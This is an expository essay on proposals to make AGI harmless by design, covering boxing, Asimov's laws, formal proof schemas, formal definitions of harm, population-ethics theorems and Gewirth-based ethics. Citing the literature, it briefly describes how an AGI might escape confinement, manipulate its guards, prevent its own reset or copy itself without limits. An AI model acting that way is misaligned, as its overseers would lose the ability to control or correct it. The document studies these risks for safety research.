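# Building the preservation of human welfare into an AI system as a logical necessity

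## The proposal, and what a logical guarantee would have to prove

Built-in safety is a proposal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. Its supporters want the system's own structure to make it harmless, so that nobody could remove the safety without building a different system. They contrast this with external safety measures, such as rules, filters, monitors or confinement, added around a system that could run without them. In the most ambitious version, it would be logically impossible for the machine to harm people, because an accurate description of the system and its surroundings would contradict the statement that human welfare had suffered.

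No one has yet given a proof of that kind for a general system. Researchers have proved smaller results that are easy to mistake for a complete proof. Judging these results requires being clear about what "logically necessary" means and what a complete proof would have to contain.

### Safety from outside and safety by design

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey that went online in December 2014, sorts the field's proposals into three groups: actions for society to take, such as regulating research; external constraints, which people impose on an AGI to limit the damage it can do; and internal constraints, which are part of the AGI's design.

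The best-known external constraint is confinement, or "boxing", in which the AGI runs in a sealed environment with little access to the outside world. Its operators might also wipe its memory after each job, mix in questions with known answers to catch it lying, or leave a valuable resource in a forbidden place and see whether it goes there.

Most of the appeal of built-in safety comes from doubts about external constraints. A system capable enough to need confinement may be capable enough to escape it. Sotala and Yampolskiy found near agreement in the literature that such constraints might "buy time" with less advanced systems but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that an AI must affect people in some way to be useful to them, but information leaks out of a sealed world as soon as they observe it. An AGI that knows some human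 psychology could manipulate the people guarding it. The mathematician I. J. Good warned that a superhuman machine might find ways to prevent its own reset. Using other AGIs as guards would require those AGIs to be safe, so Sotala and Yampolskiy treat such schemes as variants of internal constraint. Owners also have an ongoing commercial reason to loosen the restrictions, because an AGI that acts freely serves them better than a confined one.

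These arguments concern what a very capable system could do, and they are stronger the more capable the system is assumed to be. They count against relying on external measures alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy still see confinement as a useful first line of defence, especially for a team that builds an AGI unexpectedly, though they worry that it would give such a team a false sense of security.

Their category of internal constraints is wider than built-in safety. It includes a programmed limit on how fast an AGI may improve itself. They warn that an AGI might treat such a limit as one more problem to solve on the way to its goals, perhaps by copying itself without the limit. Such a limit is part of the program but still detachable. A safety feature therefore counts as external here if the system could carry on without it.

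### Robots that could not help it

The idea appeared in fiction long before it appeared in engineering. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* dates Isaac Asimov's First Law to a story of May 1941 and the full set of three to March 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or stand by while they come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people, and the Third requires it to protect itself. When two laws conflict, the earlier one takes precedence. In *Runaround*, Asimov (1942) has an engineer describe the three as the rules "built most deeply into a robot's positronic brain", which is the stories' imaginary hardware. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, Asimov explained that he wanted robots to be engineered to safety standards like any other machine, and to be sympathetic "because they couldn't help it".

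Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954) describes most exactly what this would involve. In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong forum post *Asimov on building robots without the First Law* (2023), a detective asks why nobody builds a robot without the First Law. The roboticist answers that even a small change to a positronic brain can take a factory's research staff a year, and that it would take longer if they didn't start from a standard theory of the circuits. The Three Laws are part of that theory, so a brain without them would need a new basic theory, which he estimates would take fifty years to develop.

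Asimov's laws are built-in safety in the full sense, since removing them means building a different machine, but they are not logically necessary. A robot without the laws involves no contradiction in Asimov's world. Building one would take half a century of work that no one there wants to do. The LessWrong post concludes that if Asimov's setting were more like ours, robots without the laws would soon exist.

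*Runaround* also shows a built-in law failing to protect anyone. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to repair their shield against the sun. The manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law, which requires self-preservation, in this expensive model, and the engineer who gives the order treats it as routine and doesn't mention that lives depend on it. The robot circles the selenium pool, stuck between obedience and self-preservation, while the men face death by heat. It breaks none of its laws, but it fails because of the relative strength of the two rules and because it doesn't know the men are in danger. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the laws are too ambiguous to implement, and an exact version of them would contradict itself in many situations.

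In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) turned the aim from a fictional idea into a design proposal. He wrote the nearly book-length document for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to describe the design features and cognitive architecture of a benevolent AI. He accepted two working rules. The first is that a solution may not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution might work well for a while and then fail utterly. The second is that a cautious designer assumes nobody can constrain the AI by force. Together, these rules eliminate nearly every external measure, so the AI's benevolence has to come from the design of the system itself.

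### Three things "logically necessary" can mean

A statement is logically necessary, given certain premises, if denying it contradicts those premises. People who say that a safe AGI would preserve human welfare "of necessity" may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in value.

One is true by definition. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for "a set of external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly'", without tying it to any particular internal mechanism. By that usage, a Friendly AI does not go about harming people, just as a widow has lost a spouse. The definition makes this certain and can specify a goal, but someone still has to show that a given machine meets it. The same is true when a designer labels a component "benevolence module" and then reasons from the label.

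Another claim is that harmlessness follows from agency itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a proposal by András Kornai, who drew on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's view that any rational agent must, as a matter of logic, conclude that it should respect the freedom and well-being of others. If that were right, making a system rational would also make it safe. Many researchers expect the opposite. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and concludes that a system will not acquire good goals just by getting smarter. The two positions conflict unless "rational", in Gewirth's sense, means much more than "intelligent".

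The remaining claim is that, given stated premises, one can prove that a particular program never does a certain thing. It is the most modest of the three and the only one about an actual machine. Even if Gewirth's argument is sound, an AGI's builders would have to show two things before they could apply it to their program: that the program is a rational agent of the relevant kind, and that it acts on the conclusions it is committed to. Both are claims about a particular program under stated premises. Every guarantee eventually depends on a claim of this kind, so it is worth stating exactly.

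### The guarantee as a schema

S, E ⊢ W(t), for every time t

A proof shows that, given a description of the system (S) and a model of its environment (E), the welfare condition (W) holds at every time t.

S is the system description. For a program, it specifies what the program does next, given its memory and latest input. The description may be wrong about the actual machine.

E is the environment model, the formal description of the world that the proof relies on for the effects of actions. It usually allows a range of courses of events rather than predicting a single one. For example, it may allow anyone to press any button at any moment. A wider range makes the guarantee cover more but makes the proof harder to find. If E allows anything to happen, no proof exists, because E then allows an earthquake to kill someone, which would violate W.

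W is the formal welfare condition, meant to be true of exactly those outcomes in which human welfare is preserved. The sign ⊢ means that the conclusion can be derived from S and E in a finite number of steps, each following a rule of logic. A verifier, a program that checks whether a system or an action meets its specification, can check these steps mechanically. The phrase "for every time t" means that the guarantee must always hold, both on the first day and after ten years of learning.

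The schema means that three statements cannot all be true: the system is as S describes it, the world is as E describes it, and W fails at some time. Only this combination is ruled out, so human welfare can still be lost. If W does fail, it follows only that S or E was false. Contradictory premises imply anything, including perfect safety, so anyone who offers such a proof should also show that S and E can both be true.

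### A lift that never moves with its doors open

A simple lift controller can show the whole pattern. The lift's motor is either on or off, and its doors are either open or closed. The specification, the exact statement of what the system must or must not do, is that the motor is never on while the doors are open. The lift starts with its motor off and its doors closed, and the controller can take four actions.

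| Action | The controller takes it only when | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start the motor | the doors are closed | motor on, doors closed |
| Open the doors | the motor is off | motor off, doors open |
| Stop the motor | (no condition) | motor off |
| Close the doors | (no condition) | doors closed |

The proof is by induction. The starting state meets the specification. Each row of the table ends with the motor off, the doors closed, or both, so no action can lead to the forbidden state. The lift therefore never reaches that state, after any number of actions in any order.

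The proof covers every possible sequence of button presses, whereas a tester tries only a few thousand. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise a similar objection to training an AGI by reward or artificial evolution, which may produce correct behaviour in tests but doesn't guarantee it in other situations.

The proof also relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook: the door sensor is accurate, the doors move only when the controller moves them, two actions never take effect at the same instant, and the car stays still whenever the motor is off. If a passenger forces the doors open between floors, or a worn brake slips, someone may fall into the shaft even though the theorem is correct.

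Meeting the specification also does not ensure passengers' welfare. A lift that never moves satisfies it, as does one that sits between two floors during a fire or one whose doors close on a hand. To rule out the lift that never moves, the engineers would have to add a condition such as "every call eventually brings the car" and prove that too. Asimov's clause against allowing harm through inaction is meant to fill the same gap. If a technician later loads new software, the proof no longer covers the controller that runs the lift.

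The lift has four possible states, but for a general system the numbers grow quickly. According to *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021), a system with I possible inputs and O possible outputs has O to the power I possible ways of responding, or ten billion if there are ten of each. Size alone doesn't rule out a proof by induction, which never lists the cases one by one. But the induction needs a structure that keeps every step inside the safe region, and the lift has one because somebody designed it in.

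### Five requirements

Each part of the schema can fail separately, and so can the link between the schema and the actual machine. A guarantee of human welfare would therefore have to meet five requirements.

1. The welfare condition captures human welfare.
2. The environment model is true of the world, at least in every respect that the proof uses.
3. There is a proof.
4. The guarantee persists while the system learns and modifies itself.
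5. The physical machine behaves as its description says.

Yudkowsky summarized friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but added at once that he meant this for his fellow humans and not for a young AI. A proof can't rely on such a phrase, because people fill in its meaning from what they already know, while a proof can use only what someone has written down. Yudkowsky later used the term "philosophical failure" for building the wrong thing, so that even complete technical success would benefit nobody. A proof doesn't protect against that, and may even make matters worse. Yudkowsky's ideal was an AI that does the friendly thing even when its programmers have defined friendliness wrongly, whereas a formal guarantee ties the machine to the welfare condition W, including any mistakes in it.

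Cryptography offers a discouraging precedent for the second requirement. Sotala and Yampolskiy recall that researchers proved many communication protocols secure and that attackers later broke implementations of them. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions did not match how the protocols worked in practice. A protocol exchanges only a few message types, and a lift deals with doors and buttons, but an AGI's environment includes human beings and whatever they decide to do with its output. Nobody has a formal model of that environment reliable enough to trust with a life.

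The 2021 paper on interactive proofs stated that, to its author's knowledge, no one had found a way to construct a provably safe AGI, or even methods of proof that would apply to one. It suggests accepting proofs with a tiny chance of error. For example, a colour-blind examiner can test someone who claims to see that two wallets differ in colour. In each round, she either switches the wallets behind her back or leaves them as they were, then asks which is which. A bluffer has an even chance of guessing right each time, so the chance of passing k rounds is 1 in 2 to the power k. This lets a weak examiner check a much stronger party. But the method needs a precisely defined property, such as the colour of a wallet or whether a number is prime, and according to the paper, the field has no precise definition of "safety". The method lowers the chance of accepting a false claim, but it does not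 help meet the first two requirements.

An AGI differs most from a lift in persistence. It can modify itself, by changing its own program or building a successor, and this replaces the S in the schema with something else. The 2021 paper considers a series of AGI generations, each more powerful than the last, and notes that a safe first generation is not enough if the second can switch it off. Each generation would have to prove the next one safe before handing over. A system can also drift while its rules stay the same, because the meaning of their terms may change. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat an example from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, in which an AGI might hold that painlessly killing someone who will die within a microsecond anyway is no crime if it serves some other good. Such an AGI should not be free to redefine its units of time, because the same rule could then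 permit killing people who had much longer to live.

The last requirement concerns the machine as a physical object. Memory chips fail, and code does not always do what its programmers believe it does, which is the "technical failure" half of Yudkowsky's distinction. Everitt and colleagues point out a further difficulty for an AGI, which is that the usual theory of agents assumes a sharply bounded entity that interacts with the world only through its actions and observations. A robot is part of the world it acts on, so dividing the premises into S and E is an idealisation. Neither description covers effects outside the robot's actions and observations, such as damage to its own circuits, unless somebody adds them.

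Everitt and colleagues list getting the goals right and keeping a system to its goals as separate problems. The separation matters when reading claims of success, because solving one problem does not solve another. A flawless proof based on a false model of the environment guarantees nothing about the world. A system that misses one of the five may still be harmless, just as many lifts have run for decades without a proof, but it lacks the guarantee. Showing that a guarantee is missing is much easier than showing that none is possible. Sotala and Yampolskiy left open whether one is possible. They wrote that verifying that a change to an AGI's code preserves its respect for human values "might even prove impossible", but they still wanted researchers to try because they saw no other way to high confidence.

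## Writing human welfare as a formal condition

Whoever writes the welfare condition W has to settle every question about welfare before the proof begins, including whose welfare counts. "Everyone now alive" leaves out children born next year, while "everyone who will ever live" includes people whose existence may depend on what the system does.

Whoever writes the condition must also decide what welfare consists of. Philosophers usually choose among three accounts. On an experience account, a life goes well if it feels good from the inside, so a machine could do well by keeping everyone contentedly drugged. On a preference account, a life goes well if the person gets what they want, so a machine could do well by talking people into wanting only what it can easily supply. On a list account, goods such as health, friendship and knowledge improve a life whether or not the person wants them,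 so a machine may force on people things they would refuse. Even with the account fixed, someone has to choose whose judgement to use. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) mentions a parent who doesn't give a child ice cream. Whether this harms the child may depend on whether one goes by the child's preferences or the parent's.

W must also account for time, risk and the baseline for comparison. A vaccination hurts today and protects for years, so a condition that must hold at every moment will forbid it unless W covers welfare over whole lives. Almost every action carries some chance of hurting someone, so W must specify how much risk is tolerable. It must also specify whether "worse off" means worse off than yesterday, than if the system had done nothing, or than if it had done the best it could.

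*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that nobody can capture all this in a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is. According to the paper, people's sense of value comes from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, and most of it is implicit. That is a good reason to expect any formula to leave something out, but it doesn't prove that a complete formula is impossible, since the formula could be very long. W also has to specify less than a utility function does, because it doesn't have to rank the outcomes in which welfare is preserved.

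### Why "never lower anyone's welfare" forbids almost everything

No machine could satisfy the most natural candidate for W, that nobody's welfare ever falls, because people fall ill and grow old whatever the machine does. The condition therefore has to concern losses that the system brings about, but then it forbids nearly everything a useful system might do. An ambulance on its way to one patient can't reach another, and advice that wins one applicant a job means a rival doesn't get it. A delivery van adds a small chance of hitting a child, so if "never" means a probability of zero, the system can't send the van out. If the van was carrying insulin, keeping it back may also lower someone's welfare.

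Suppose the designers allow each action to carry at most a one-in-a-million chance of a death. After a million independent actions at that limit, the chance of at least one death is about 63%. A system that serves a whole country would get through a million actions quickly, so its designers would need to limit the total risk over its entire lifetime and decide what justifies taking that risk.

If the condition instead allows any loss that a larger gain outweighs, it permits killing one person for organs that save five. Most people want something in between, with a limit on how much harm a given benefit can justify. Stating that limit requires measuring harm separately from benefit.

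### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed such a measure and described it as the first formal definition of harm to use causal models. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and does nothing to the rest, so it saves 60% of those who would have died and harms nobody. Treatment B cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, regardless of whether they would have survived untreated. The results for every hundred patients are as follows.

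| | No treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | – | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 50 | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments leave 80 people alive, so an agent that counts only survivors has no reason to prefer either. Doctors prefer A because B kills ten people who would have recovered without treatment.

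The definition turns this preference into a number. Let U be the welfare a person actually gets, and U* the welfare they would have got if the agent had taken some default action, here giving no treatment. Then:

harm = the expected value of max(0, U* − U)

The expectation averages over what might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. Taking the maximum with zero counts only losses, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. The benefit is the same formula with U and U* swapped. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment A has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3, while treatment B has a harm of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected welfare over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected welfare is therefore indifferent to harm, and will accept any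 extra harm in return for an equal extra benefit.

To make an agent care about harm, they subtract λ times the harm from its utility, where λ (lambda) is the agent's aversion to harm. Treatment A then scores 0.8 and treatment B scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours A. But if B is the only treatment available, an agent with λ above 3 withholds it, because leaving patients untreated scores 0.5. As a result, 30 more people in every hundred die. The rule "never harm" is the extreme case, in which no benefit is large enough to justify a harm. The mathematics does not determine which value of λ is right.

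Sometimes a large reduction in harm requires giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied the method to a published model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. In the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by 2%.

Avoiding harm also differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has $80 in the stock market and asks an AI assistant to manage it. The assistant can scale her investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to her return with certainty. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade, no matter how risk-averse it is, because the trade doesn't reduce the market's ups and downs. It treats those ups and downs as if it had caused them, so it shrinks Alice's investment to reduce them. A harm-averse assistant never lowers her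 expected return.

### What an agent needs to know to avoid harm

The paper's main theorem concerns "factual" objectives, which depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, and not on what would otherwise have happened. Expected utility and the usual reward functions are factual, and according to Richens and colleagues so are the objectives of all standard machine learning algorithms. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm, as A does compared with B. The theorem assumes a default action and at least two others, and a person who cares to some extent about outcomes, not just the agent's action. Under these assumptions, every factual objective has a policy that maximises it but becomes strictly harmful after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the agent is retrained in the new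 conditions.

A designer could patch the medical example by scoring a death under B as worse than a death under A. The patch works for these two treatments, but the theorem implies that it would fail under some other change in conditions. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, but a guarantee would have to cover it if the environment model allowed it.

The theorem doesn't apply to the penalised objective, which Richens and colleagues prove is never strictly harmful in any environment for any positive λ. But the agent has to know the true causal model, because outcome statistics don't reveal who would have lived without treatment. In the example, a trial would find 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it. Given those rates, the treatment could cause the deaths of anywhere from 0 to 20 of every hundred patients treated. So to rule out harm in this sense, W has to refer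 to what would have happened otherwise, not just list acceptable outcomes, and the environment model E has to be correct about those hypothetical outcomes.

### Who chooses the baseline

Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below that level and if taking the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. Their test for causation can hold some facts as they actually were while changing the action.

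Beckers and colleagues illustrate the need for their test with a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. If harm only means leaving people worse off than they would have been without the bombing, the drone did no harm, since the refugees would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues' test holds fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees would then have survived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them. Richens and colleagues can get the same answer by counting only certain causal paths from the action to the outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets whoever builds the model choose the paths that give the desired verdict.

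The two definitions also give different results for treatment A. Of the 20 patients in a hundred who die on it, 16 would have lived on treatment B. With survival as the default level, A harmed those 16 by Beckers and colleagues' definition, while its harm is zero by Richens and colleagues' definition. The second result is closer to how doctors talk, since they would normally call A less effective for those patients, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues describe another medical case, in which a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the disease. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero by Richens and colleagues' definition. They answer that the right default for this question is no treatment.

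Each team can usually get a sensible verdict by picking the right default, but neither offers a general rule for picking it. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. For example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects a tip.

Whether an action strictly harms someone also depends on which options the model includes. In their car example, a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures its passenger, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more. If those are the only two options, the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the stationary car. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly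 harmed him.

This is useful in court, where both sides can see exactly what they disagree about. It is a serious gap in a formal guarantee, because the designers would have to fix the default and the options in advance for every situation the system might meet. Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general under Beckers and colleagues' definition. They don't expect this to matter in practice, because they expect models to have few variables. That is reasonable for a car crash, but an AGI's model of the world would have many.

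### Comparing whole populations

So far we have assumed that the same people exist whatever the agent does. But policies on health, housing or climate also change who is born, and "worse off than otherwise" has no clear meaning for someone who would otherwise not have existed. We have to compare populations instead, and philosophers have proved that plausible principles for doing so contradict one another.

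Eckersley (2019) applied these results to AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. The simplest one he uses comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and has four conditions. To see how they clash, using invented numbers, suppose welfare runs from 0, a life barely worth living, to 100, and the starting population is a million people who all have 90.

1. Raise those million people to 91 and add 99 million people at 1. Everyone already there gains and the newcomers' lives are worth living, so the result is not worse than the start. This is the Dominance Addition Condition.
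2. Put all 100 million people at 2. This removes the inequality and raises total welfare from 190 million to 200 million, so the result is at least as good as the unequal population. This is the Inequality Aversion Condition, which requires it for some sufficiently large group of newcomers.
3. Raise all 100 million people from 2 to 3. Everyone gains and all stay equal, so this is better. This is the Egalitarian Dominance Condition.
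4. Compare the 100 million people at 3 with the original million at 90. By the Quality Condition, some population of very happy people is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the original million are such a population, they are at least as good as the 100 million.

The first three steps make the 100 million people at 3 better than the original million. The fourth makes the original million at least as good, so no ranking can satisfy all four conditions. Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from people's judgements doesn't help, because their judgements contain the same conflict. He also thinks it irresponsible to build one of the unwelcome conclusions into a machine while people disagree so much about which to accept.

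He proposes two ways for the system to represent uncertainty. It can treat some pairs of populations as impossible to compare. He proves that at least two links in the cycle must then be undecided, because if only one were, the others together would settle it. Alternatively, the system can give each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four links, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one link has a 25% or higher probability of being broken. For a cycle of n links, that minimum is 1/n.

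The system still has to decide what to do. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, but he calls none of them ideal. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain goals would not take power from other agents unless those agents threatened a wide range of objectives.

The theorem is about rankings, but W only has to be true or false. A condition such as "nobody is tortured" ranks nothing, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem does apply if W requires the future to be no worse than some baseline, because "no worse" is a ranking. Someone who wants W to cover future people can therefore settle for fixed minimum standards or give up at least one of the four conditions.

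### When the words lose their meaning

Even a perfect condition has to be written in terms that refer to things in the system's model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what happens when the system replaces that model. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. If its new model contains no atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything.

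Defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs might avoid the problem, because those inputs stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, and an agent could manipulate its inputs without improving anything.

He suggests translating the goal instead. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. His program searches for mappings in both directions between the old and new models that keep their predictions about movements and sensations as close as possible. The right-hand end of the new corridor maps to the right-hand end of the old one, so the goal carries over. But the middle place maps to each of the two old inner places with a probability of about one half. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the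 four old places, an agent in the middle of the new corridor would have half achieved it.

That would be a problem for W, which has to be either true or false. "No person dies" is clear as long as each person has one body and one brain. If a system came to describe minds as patterns that can be copied, paused or merged, someone would have to decide what counts as a death, and the proof couldn't settle the question because it uses the old terms. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and meant only to open the problem.

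### Protecting agency instead of carrying out intentions

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that designers cannot safely avoid the difficulty of defining welfare by building a system that does what people intend, even if the system is truthful and seeks no power for itself. People's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which would include the AI. A system scored on how well it satisfies intentions can raise its score by making them simpler and more predictable, and people may still feel in control.

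One proposal is to protect agency directly, meaning people's future ability to choose among worthwhile goals and achieve them. In the formal version, each goal open to a person has a value that reflects both how much it would contribute to long-term well-being and how achievable it is. A person's agency is the sum of these values. The AI evaluates each action by its effect on the agency of everyone affected, separately from any reward.

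A plain sum would let a large gain in one goal make up for the complete loss of another. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor. As written, the formula fails if a destroyed goal is worth 0, because multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0. For example, if two goals are worth 5 each and an action raises one to 12 and destroys the other, the total goes from 10 to 12 and the action looks like an improvement. Subtracting a penalty based on the size of the loss would fix this.

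More fundamentally, the formula covers only goals that promote well-being and values them by their contribution to it, so the definition of agency relies on the account of welfare it was supposed to replace. The definition also requires predicting how each action will change the options of everyone it affects. Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge the computational burden and suggest checking actions against basic principles such as essential human rights. That check is closer to something a verifier could use, provided someone writes the rights down precisely.

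### Measuring flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) take the opposite approach in *Optimising for Flourishing* by trying to measure how well people's lives are going. They use six dimensions of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Each combines survey answers with other data, such as rates of chronic illness or participation in community groups. The flourishing score is a weighted sum of the six. "Return on Flourishing" is the change in that score divided by the resources spent, judged against what would have happened without the intervention.

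A weighted sum has the same weakness as a plain sum of goals, and Ruan and colleagues deal with that weakness better. Under their rule, an AI project should normally go ahead only if no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold and no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, however good the total. In their invented example, a company's AI system raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The system doesn't automatically pass, and the company has to redesign it.

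Thresholds of this kind are closer to W than anything else here, because each is either met or not. But nobody has set them. Ruan and colleagues propose that the people affected help set them. They also say that their weights are uncalibrated, that no field trial has validated the framework, and that it isn't ready to serve as an AI's reward function. The indicators are also ambiguous. More sick leave may mean that workers are less healthy, or that they now feel able to stay at home when ill. A company can investigate which is true, but a proof about the indicator would hold either way.

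Someone also has to decide what flourishing is. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) argues that AI systems should actively support flourishing, but warns that treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise leads to paternalism. It points out that the ingredients of a good life vary with culture and circumstance, and argues that people and communities should define flourishing for themselves. W would then have to refer to whatever people currently endorse, and a system able to influence them could satisfy W by changing what they endorse. Mitelut and colleagues saw the same danger in carrying out people's intentions.

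## An agent that would contradict itself by doing harm

Designers could leave much of the welfare condition unwritten if an AGI could work out, just from being an agent, that it must not harm people. This is the most literal form of the idea that harm would be logically impossible. András Kornai proposes restraining AGIs this way, using the argument from Alan Gewirth's work of moral philosophy, *Reason and Morality* (1978).

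### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth puts the argument in the first person, because he wants to show what any agent must accept from its own point of view, whatever it happens to value. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, lists the main steps. With the reason for the last one spelled out, they are:

1. I do something voluntarily for a purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good. This only means that I value it enough to act on it, so the purpose can be trivial or wicked.
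3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, even if nobody else does, and other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. Every other agent has the same ground, so every agent has the same right.

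The conclusion is the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires each agent to respect the "generic rights" of everyone its actions affect, as well as its own. The rights are generic because every agent needs freedom and well-being, whatever its purposes. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by unforced choice. Well-being begins with life and a stable mind and extends to things like accurate information and further education. This idea of well-being is narrower than most accounts of welfare because it includes only what people need in order to act.

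Suppose a man wants to steal a car. He values having it, and he needs life, health and freedom of movement to take it, so he objects to anyone killing him or locking him up. The only reason he can give is that he has purposes to pursue, but so does the car's owner. If the thief says that having purposes isn't enough to give the owner any rights, he can no longer claim rights for himself on that basis.

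In his own restatement, Gewirth wrote that every agent must hold "on pain of contradiction" that he has these rights. The steps describe what an agent must accept, so even a successful argument wouldn't show that rights exist apart from anyone's point of view. The contradiction is also unusual. Deryck Beyleveld, a legal philosopher who has defended the argument for decades, says in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld* that an agent who rejects the duties misunderstands what being an agent involves, but that the duties are not truths of logic or definition. He regrets using the phrase "logically required" in parts of his earlier book.

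Many philosophers reject the argument. Kornai quotes Kai Nielsen's verdict that its central thesis "just has to be wrong" and E. J. Bond's complaint that it turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai readily accepts Bond's description, since it implies that a more competent machine should be less wicked.

### A limit on every possible AGI

Kornai starts from limits that mathematics places on every machine. No AGI will square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or goals, and we know this without looking at its program. He hopes to bind AGIs to an ethical principle in the same way. He aims only to rule out an existential threat, not to predict what an AGI will do or say what it ought to do in every situation, and he accepts that the argument will leave some human values unprotected.

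Kornai turns to mathematics because he thinks no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. Mass extinctions happen naturally about once in a hundred million years, and he wants AGI to add no more danger than that. Assuming the fastest processor that physics could allow, he calculates that an AGI may make at most one fatal error in 10^64 logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to only about 12 digits. Mathematicians also make mistakes, and a faulty proof of the Four Colour Theorem, published in 1879, stood for eleven years. Kornai therefore wants a proof that is simple enough for many people to follow and that a computer has checked. Gewirth's argument runs to 380 pages, and Beyleveld's outline of it to 60, so Kornai called on researchers to formalise it.

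In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) developed the idea as an alternative to alignment, the usual approach of training an AI system to follow human values. They think alignment has no well-defined target because people disagree about values. They also expect a developing agent to get better at escaping any constraint that others impose on it. Its trained values may fade, but they argue that its rationality "can only increase", because more rational systems would outcompete less rational ones. An agent able to carry out the formal proof of Gewirth's principle might then be safe "out of logical necessity". They call this a "safety dividend", since the same improvement in rationality would make the system both more capable and safer.

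They describe much of this as a research plan. They propose a hybrid of a learned system, which supplies drives, experience and hunches, and a theorem prover, which makes strict deductions. In experiments, the hybrid would run in a sandbox and could act only by using theorem provers and submitting verified proofs. It would work through four series of tasks, starting with understanding formulas and moving on to word problems and ordinary mathematical proofs. In the last series, it would translate moral problems from English into a logic of obligation and reason about them. They also want to translate the signals between the two parts into simple words so that people can follow them.

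The learned part needs something to care about, so Kornai and colleagues suggest treating hardware trouble, such as a voltage outside its normal range or a memory error, as pain, and giving the system ways to avoid it. They add that an ethics board should oversee the work once a system can feel pain. They intend the sandbox, an external safety measure, only for the experimental stage.

### What the computer checked

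Four years after Kornai called for a formal proof, *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2018) presented one that a computer can verify. Its first theorem was that every agent, from its own point of view, has a right to its own freedom and well-being. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger theorem, that from every agent's point of view all agents have this right.

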